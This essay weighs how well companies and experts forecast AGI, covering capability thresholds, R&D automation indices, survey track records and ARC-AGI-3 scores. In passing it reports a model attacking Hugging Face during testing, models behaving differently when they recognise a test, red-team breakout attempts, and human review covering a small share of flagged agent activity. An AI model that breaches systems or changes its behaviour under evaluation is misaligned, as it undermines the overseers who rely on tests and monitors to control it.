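The safety chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to divide each serious risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution and can draw on other companies' forecasts, but the signatory has to give its reasons and assumptions. The code also requires a safety margin for limitations and uncertainties in the assessment.

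An estimate of this kind is much better evidence than OpenAI's public notices, because a forecast of "the near future" has no date by which it can be proved wrong. If a company gives a 70% chance of crossing a threshold within a year, and makes similar estimates for many thresholds, people can eventually count how often it was right. Outsiders may have trouble doing this, since signatories send their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office and may publish only summaries.

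OpenAI has started to rely more on frequent checks. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after Astra neared the Critical level. Constantin says the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by the company's own staff, and release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

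Frequent checks reduce the need for foresight but do not remove it, because a company can measure a dangerous ability only in a model that already has it. Harm can occur during the test itself, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These precautions must work for a model whose abilities nobody has measured yet.

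### Thresholds based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed another kind of threshold in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each level of general capability. They would define the levels using perplexity, the transformed training loss, alongside other evaluations. They call perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published an essay on 22 November asking developers to agree on shared measures of progress, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports.

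Perplexity thresholds could give builders a long warning. A developer whose forecasts were as good as OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss could tell before training starts whether a model will pass a given perplexity, which isn't possible with any test of hacking or biology.

Gwern Branwen's objection that perplexity does not show what a model can do still applies. Pachocki himself concedes that perplexity misses the improvements from step-by-step reasoning and that laboratories would find it hard to compare their values, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but measured it on internal code, so outsiders cannot check the figures.

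Altman and Brockman also propose that the criteria for passing the first threshold focus on how reliably developers can monitor a model. OpenAI had reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The proposal makes sense as a safety rule, but someone still has to choose the perplexity at which it applies, and there is no known value at which models become unmanageable.

### How much of the research AI does

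The threshold closest to AGI is the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* puts this first among the company's goals, though OpenAI wants to keep people involved as the system improves itself. Under the company's safety policy, a model is High in self-improvement if it is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career assistant, and Critical if it can fully automate research, for instance by producing new generations of models five times as fast. In February 2026 OpenAI judged GPT-5.3-Codex to be below High.

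In October 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, it announced that it had the intern. It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities.

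A target announced eleven months ahead and met on time would be a better forecast than any in the table. But a goal differs from a forecast because a company can concentrate its effort on meeting it. OpenAI also chose the definition and judged the result itself. The evidence fits a fairly weak intern. OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed. The definition allows for that because it assumes people direct the work, but it leaves open how much direction is too much.

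The company also claimed that its agents do three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). The ratio measures the volume of work, so a day an agent spends on a bad idea raises it as much as a day spent on a good one.

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a more systematic measure, its R&D Automation Index. The company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026) describes the scale used, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls leading, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

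Anthropic took about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including messages and documents. It grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned each kind a level. The share of work at AL4 rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. None of the work was at AL5, and more than 90% involved at least collaboration between people and AI.

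The main weakness is that a Claude model rates Claude's work. By these figures, Claude collaborated without leading on at least 64% of the work. If the rating model mistakenly counted one in ten of those tasks as led by Claude, the index would rise by more than six points. A constant bias would distort the trend less than the level, but nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the bias is constant.

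Some of the jump could also come from the scoring, as it did on many language-model benchmarks. If a task counts as led by Claude when Claude does at least 75% of it, and Claude's share of a typical task rises from 50% to 65% to 80%, the index goes from zero to a large number in one step, even though Claude's share rose steadily. Anthropic could get more warning by tracking the share of each task that Claude does.

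The same report shows that builders can inspect little of their agents' behaviour in person. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and human reviewers receive only the 50 or so with the highest priority. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which weakens measurements of this kind, including some in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

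Outsiders' assessments are less favorable than the companies' own. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam judged OpenAI's results on real research tasks to be flat. Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested agents directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They took research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave them to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on one of the questions.

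Two papers are a very small sample, and both companies have released better models since July. The authors might also have judged a machine's answer to their own question too harshly. Still, the result fits METR's finding that none of the evaluations its test models designed were useful, and an index in which no work is fully autonomous. AI seems to have taken over much of the labour of research before it can reliably decide what is worth doing. If that judgement is the last ability missing, an index based on the amount of work could approach 100% without showing when AI will acquire it.

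### Whether research has sped up

A company can also measure whether progress is getting faster, regardless of who does the work. Anthropic has used a threshold of AI that makes two years of progress happen in one, based on the average rate from 2018 to 2024. In a 2025 version of its policy, it estimated that effective computation had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so the threshold would be growth of 35 times 35, or roughly 1,000-fold, in a single year.

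In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration, published on 5 November, does not necessarily conflict with that. METR had data on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed most of it to AI. Even with access to those models and eleven weeks to investigate, METR could not tell whether Anthropic's acceleration was above or below twofold, because its 95% interval included 2.

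A threshold defined as a rate is also slow to detect. If an index normally rises by 15 points a year and the pace doubles, the index is only 2.5 points above the old trend after two months, and a single unusually good model could account for that. After a year the gap is 15 points, which is hard to miss, but by then the company has made two years of progress at the old pace. Requiring the acceleration to be sustained reduces false alarms but lengthens this delay.

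Staff might notice a change before the index shows it. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the estimate staff gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. These estimates are impressions from informal polls and interviews. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people have not necessarily become better at judging their own speed.

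Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, the effect on progress could be much smaller. If AI made half of the research process 12 times as fast but left the other half, such as waiting for large training runs, unchanged, the whole process would go about 1.85 times as fast. Any large further acceleration would then require speeding up the slow half. METR did not see evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress, and it saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. People were still in control of the research at the time.

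ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the removal of much of the evidence from the published version, saying it was commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, and he promised an analysis by Anthropic itself. McCandlish, who leads much of the company's safety work and could see what it had redacted, wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

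## The forecasting record of insiders and experts

People can sometimes forecast well even when they can't measure how fast they are progressing, so the builders' past predictions are also worth checking. If people close to the work have usually predicted better than others, an insider's claim that AGI is near deserves extra weight.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), a well-known study that contained a spreadsheet error, concluded that expertise made no difference. It used a collection of 257 predictions about AI dating back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI as capable as a person. Stuart Armstrong turned each of these into a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year of even odds if there was one. Of the 62 predictions that the study counted as expert, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39%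 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. Experts tend to predict well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody who predicts the date of AGI gets that kind of feedback. (They also tested the joke that researchers always expect AI just before their own deaths. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.)

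Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that Armstrong and Sotala had separated experts from non-experts using a column that actually recorded whether a prediction rested on expert intuition alone. As a result, Rodney Brooks, who had made more than one prediction, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

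| Forecasters | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The people trying to build AGI were much more optimistic than other AI researchers, and their predictions were more like those of futurists than those of their colleagues. The table cannot show who was right, because many of the predictions are still untested. The 65 predictions in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the data, have a median date of 2030, so at least half of them can't be checked yet.

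Published predictions are also a biased sample. AI Impacts suggests that they lean early because optimists are more likely to enter the field and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the 1970s correctly predicted that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, but people remember Herbert Simon's forecast that it would arrive by 1985.

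Surveys avoid the second bias but not the first. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) noted that of the 170 people who answered an earlier survey, 72 had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the hundred most cited AI researchers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reported a survey of people at three conferences in 2018. Attendees of the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than the others and were more certain of them. They may have known more, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to attend conferences about it.

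### Every task or every occupation

The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people replied. Most of them estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 45 years. A smaller group estimated when machines could take over every occupation, and its combined forecast was 122 years. (Yudkowsky's essay gives the two figures as 44 and 121.)

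An occupation is made up of tasks, so the date for all occupations should not be later than the date for all tasks. Part of the gap may come from the order of the questions. The smaller group first gave dates for four particular jobs, then for a job they expected to be among the last to go, and only then for all jobs, which pushed the final answer later. One of the four jobs was AI researcher, for which the median ranged from 80 years among people educated in Europe to 124 among those educated in North America. As a group, the respondents therefore expected machines to outperform people at every task several decades before machines could do AI research, the respondents' own work.

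A smaller change to the question also moves the forecast dates. Some people named the year in which the chance would reach 50%, while others gave the chance within 10, 25 and 50 years. Both methods collect the same information, but the second produces later forecasts.

AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times. The first three rows below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the last from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

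| Date of survey | 50% chance of machines doing every task better | 50% chance of machines able to do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date by which researchers expect machines to be able to do every task moved 19 years closer in eight years. Forecasters who use their evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that researchers keep reacting too slowly. But 13 of the 19 years came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared, and a single large surprise is much weaker evidence that researchers are slow to react.

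AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest round of the survey. It came out in September 2026, when the opinions it describes were already 21 months old. The survey probably also includes too few builders, because AI Impacts finds respondents through academic publications, and Portfolio reports that the leading companies now publish less in the venues it searches.

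Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has more recent dates, from a panel surveyed in April and May 2026 that included AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The institute defined AGI demandingly, as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

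The 2050 date is easy to misread because it applies only if AGI arrives this century. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and reach even odds only in the late 2050s. The question also concerns what panelists will agree on, which may lag behind the event. (According to the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report on the panel after critics complained that it had blurred a distinction of this kind.)

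Medians hide a lot of disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. In October 2026 the website Cybernews polled 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22% said that AGI already existed and 24% expected it within two years, but 52% thought it would take a fundamental discovery. A press poll this small is weak evidence about the whole field, but it shows that researchers who read the same papers can differ by decades.

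### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, but some forecasts of lesser abilities can now be checked. In 2016, researchers did not expect AI to outdo people at writing high-school essays until 2026, but language models could arguably do so by 2023. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that later occurred.

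| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on the MMLU exam questions | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected too little progress, but the experts were closer on all four results, by a factor of two to four. If the results were independent, multiplying these factors would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four came from better language models, so together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. Across all 38 questions that had come due, including those on energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

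The institute's newer panel has made a similar mistake. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the score is weak evidence of five years of progress in a few weeks. GPT-5.2 solved five problems, and a score of 14% would have meant solving about two. Earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them.

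In April 2026, the best 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks was 1.5 hours. The panel's experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' forecast is almost exactly what METR's older doubling time of seven months would give. METR's newer doubling time of about three and a half months would give nearly eight hours. The experts could have made a much better forecast from public data by relying on the recent trend instead of the longer-term one.

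People who expect rapid progress do not always underestimate it. Around the start of 2025, a group of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI, forecast how far AI would progress by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
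| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Half of these forecasters expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030, but they predicted the benchmarks no better than those who expected this later. A good record over one year therefore does not show whose AGI dates to believe. Forecasters who agree about next year's scores could still disagree completely about how much those scores matter.

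Outsiders and builders can be compared almost directly on one question, whether OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and similar weapons to High during 2025. The 421 forecasters gave this a 30% chance. OpenAI's own warning in February 2025 was the better forecast, since the company applied the High rating in July, but OpenAI had unpublished test results and decided the outcome itself.

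### What the builders predicted

Laboratory heads rarely attach probabilities to their public predictions, and people tend to repeat only the striking ones. Some are still specific enough to check, and *2025 in AI predictions* grades those by Elon Musk and Victor Taelin in this table.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI, 2024 | AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false | Too early |
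| Victor Taelin, HOC | His company would have AGI by the end of 2025 | False | Too early |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code within three to six months | Over 80% of Anthropic's own new code in May 2026 | Too early |
| Dario Amodei, planning for 2026 | Anthropic would grow tenfold in a year | Growth at an 80-fold yearly rate in the first quarter | Too low |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Agents would advance faster than they did, as he said in July 2026 | Slower than he expected | Too early |

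Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 on his forecast, so he probably wasn't just trying to impress investors. He defined AGI narrowly, as a program that could prove theorems with a computer's help as well as he could. He still misjudged how far he had to go, even though he was the builder and had chosen the test himself.

Amodei's forecast for AI-written code was at least eight months too early, even for his own company, Anthropic. But Anthropic says that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of its code before February 2025, so someone who had expected that share to stay the same would have been much further off.

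His other forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. Revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold yearly rate, which means they roughly tripled in three months, while the plan allowed for a 1.8-fold increase. A few months later Zuckerberg was disappointed with agents, but he was judging how well AI worked, while Amodei was describing how many people paid for it.

Forecasts of ability and forecasts of adoption can be wrong in opposite directions. A small improvement may turn a program that customers have to check constantly into one they can use every day, so that revenue grows much faster than any test score. A company may also leave a capable model unused because nobody has changed how its staff work. The share of code that AI writes depends on both ability and adoption, so Amodei could have been wrong about the models, how quickly programmers would hand over their work, or both.

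The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, shows a similar split. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. AI also sped up research less than predicted, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated how much it was helping at the start. OpenAI's revenue, though, reached about $20 billion a year, above the forecast of $18 billion.

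The team graded itself, and averaging differently gives 75% or 84%. The scenario may not count as a forecast, but it was at least one former insider's central guess. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, explained in AXRP's *50* (2026) that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that both men moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. They were responding to evidence, but anyone who planned around their dates would have had to change the plan twice.

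Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also left OpenAI, predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) judged three of the essay's eight main predictions to be on track, one clearly wrong, and four open or too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that freely available models would fade in importance, was about the industry more than about what AI can do.

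### A fair comparison

Builders have reasons to predict early dates for AGI. Such predictions attract investors and recruits, and many builders joined because they already expected AGI soon. They also have a reason to keep quiet about dangerous abilities, which invite regulation. The 421 forecasters guessed too low on Cybench partly because many of them expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on hacking tests, but the companies did report them.

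Inside information should help most over short periods. Someone who has already used a model due for release next spring can predict next spring's test scores, but has no such advantage in forecasting 2035. A comparison of forecasters should therefore evaluate forecasts for six months, two years and ten years separately.

A test of forecasters should distinguish knowledge from optimism. Suppose an optimist gives each of ten events a 70% chance and a pessimist gives each a 30% chance. If eight happen, the optimist's average squared error is 0.17 and the pessimist's is 0.41, although neither knew which events were more likely. If only two happen, the scores are reversed. An informed forecaster would give high chances to the events that happen and low chances to the rest, and would do well in both cases. Most of the AI forecasts that can now be scored cover a few years of rapid progress, so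 people who expected a lot would tend to score well even if they knew little.

A fair test would have insiders and outsiders answer the same precisely worded questions on the same day, with probabilities. An independent judge would decide the outcomes, and the questions would exclude anything a company can bring about by changing a label or a target. Insiders could submit their answers to the judge in secret, so they could use what they know without revealing it to competitors. The judge would have to keep every forecast and compare both groups' accuracy with that of a simple extension of the trend.

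The European Union's code of practice asks companies to make estimates. These come closest to a forecasting record, though a company can influence whether its own estimates come true.

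## Proposed signs of AGI and disputes over its arrival

Researchers have often named achievements that would show artificial general intelligence was close or had arrived. AI systems have since accomplished several of these, and each time most people decided the task had needed less intelligence than they had thought.

Chess is the best-known case. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might be bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Hofstadter concluded that chess required less thought than he had supposed. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a full match the next year, although it could only play chess.

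AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, had a similar reception. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued in 2020 that the credit belonged to the people at DeepMind who had framed the problem and designed the solution. A later program, AlphaZero, learned to play world-class Go in a few hours, but he thought its scope had hardly broadened since 2017. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, which reprinted his article with objections, agreed that success at games was far from conclusive.

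IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, and *AGI Progress Report* describes talk at the time of computers working at roughly the level of a human mind. IBM then marketed Watson to hospitals as an adviser on cancer treatment, with disappointing results, and sold much of its health-data business in 2022.

Some proposed signs of AGI involve physical skills. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* cites Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight." The "coffee test", often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Language models can discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, but they would need a robot to grease a car. If AGI means doing human intellectual work,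 a machine could fail the coffee test and still count as AGI.

### Why the first success misleads

Yudkowsky describes a selection effect that makes it partly reasonable to judge a task less impressive after a machine masters it, though people who do so may also be unfairly changing the standard. Researchers overestimate how hard some tasks are for machines and underestimate how hard others are. The first impressive task that a machine masters will probably be one whose difficulty they had greatly overestimated, so the success is evidence about the task as well as the machine.

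Suppose experts list five tasks that they think need general intelligence, which they put at 100 on some scale of ability, but the tasks actually need 40, 70, 100, 130 and 160. When a machine reaches 40, it masters the first task, and anyone who trusts the list will think it has reached 100. It doesn't reach 100 until it masters the third task. The experts' errors cancel out over the whole list, so the number of tasks that machines have mastered is a better guide than the first success.

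This works only if the experts underestimate about as often as they overestimate. If they overestimated all five tasks, a machine could complete the list while still well short of general intelligence. But someone who explained away the first success, and then did the same with the fourth and fifth, would never notice that the machine had passed 100.

### Etzioni's canaries

Etzioni proposed four signs of his own, which he called canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air:

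1. A machine formulates its own learning problems. A person who wants to be independent decides to learn to drive, chooses what to practise and works out what went wrong.
2. Cars drive themselves as well as people do, even in unusual situations.
3. An AI doctor interviews patients, considers complications and consults other doctors.
4. An assistant such as Alexa can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

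The fourth canary has clearly collapsed. When Etzioni told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, Alexa had no answer, but any leading language model can now handle that problem. The second has partly collapsed. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but Etzioni said that limited services would not count until the cars drove at a human level. The third depends on permission as well as ability, because nobody can show that a machine does a doctor's whole job until it is allowed to do that job.

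The first sign is the most relevant to AGI and the hardest to judge. Etzioni saw no evidence of it in 2020, and the critic guessed that it would probably take more than ten years. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training. But people still set the company's research priorities, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by its test models to be useful. Machines now do much of the work on learning problems that people have chosen.

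Etzioni also claimed that the collapse of a canary would leave "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do. The critic replied that such demanding signs might appear only when AGI was already close, while preparation could take many years, and compared Etzioni's advice to refusing to fund disease control until a local outbreak begins. The conversation canary had collapsed by about 2023. That gave about three years' notice if Astra is AGI, but Etzioni was right about having ample time if AGI is still decades away.

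He chose his canaries by intuition. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a more systematic method, in which experts work together to map which abilities depend on which others. An ability that many others depend on makes a better canary than an impressive one that others don't depend on, such as playing chess. The map relies on the experts' judgment, so it can still include their mistakes.

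### Conversation tests

Etzioni did not count the full Turing test as a canary, or early warning sign, because he thought human-level AI would already have arrived if people could not tell a machine from a human in conversation.

Language models have arguably passed the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine, then say which was which. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a character, and 36% of the time when it was not.

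Few people concluded that AGI had arrived. Five minutes with an ordinary judge is a much weaker test than a long interrogation by someone who knows where machines fail. Years earlier, a reader of the reply to Etzioni had said that passing with such an expert as the judge would be the impressive result.

### The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can any longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for machines. This criterion reduces the selection effect, because new tasks replace those that machines master. But nobody could identify the day when inventing such tasks became impossible. People could only grow more confident that it had as their attempts kept failing.

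Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, runs the tests. Its paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* counts a system as AGI if it can learn everything people can learn, as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. About 500 members of the public tried the games. The foundation set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who finished it.

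When the ARC-AGI-3 test came out in March 2026, *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that leading models scored under 1%, while people could solve everything. The best model scored 0.50%. Soon afterwards, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another.

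The two setups use different harnesses, the software around a model that controls what tools it can use and what it remembers. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model gets all the information it needs to play, but it has to decide what to write down in notes, which are roughly all it remembers between moves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, which helps the model remember the game.

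| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points above its best score without the adapter. The information it could carry over from earlier moves affected its score much more than how hard it reasoned about each move.

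ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to compare companies fairly, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. OpenAI had already objected in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that low scores made little sense for a model that had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's view is probably the better one for judging what a system can do, since a brilliant person with amnesia might also fail these games.

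The comparison that spread after Astra's launch was still misleading, because it set Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that the site's own coverage had made the same comparison. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. A forum commenter, intenex, noted that OpenAI itself estimated about 30% for Sol with the better setup. Either way, the improvement over eight weeks was very large.

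Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says rival developers can't use the adapter, while The Next Web says any developer can use its features. Both could be true, because customers can use the features with OpenAI's models, but another company needs its own equivalent. Other companies' models soon had high scores anyway. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but not the setup that produced each score.

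The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% without a harness built by Nvidia and cleared every level with it. A developer relying on the lower, standard score would have badly underestimated a model it had already finished training.

The low scores in spring also didn't show how far away success was. On ARC-AGI-3, machines went from scoring 0.5% to solving nearly everything in less than six months. A machine that fails at puzzles ordinary people can solve isn't AGI yet, but it may be close to solving them. Similarly, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* cited weak results on the first two ARC-AGI tests as a reason to think that AGI would not even be imminent by 2030. The best scores on those tests are now 98.5% and 95.8%. The forecast may still be right, but those early results no longer support it.

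Even the designers misjudged what would stay difficult for machines. They had expected them to need many more actions than people, even after learning to finish the games. But with the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

### Whether Astra is AGI

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". According to Axios, Greg Brockman told reporters at a briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide for themselves and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era."

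ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but would not call it AGI. This was consistent with its statement when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. A test of this kind is much better at ruling AGI out than at confirming it.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI uses, posted "AGI has arrived." Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus replied within hours, saying Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question by corporate decree. Marcus's first reaction to the model itself, quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, was that it looked like a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated, because Astra builds explicit symbolic models of its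 surroundings, an approach he had recommended for nearly a decade. ARC Prize saw this in the games, where Astra invented a compact shorthand for objects, rules and plans.

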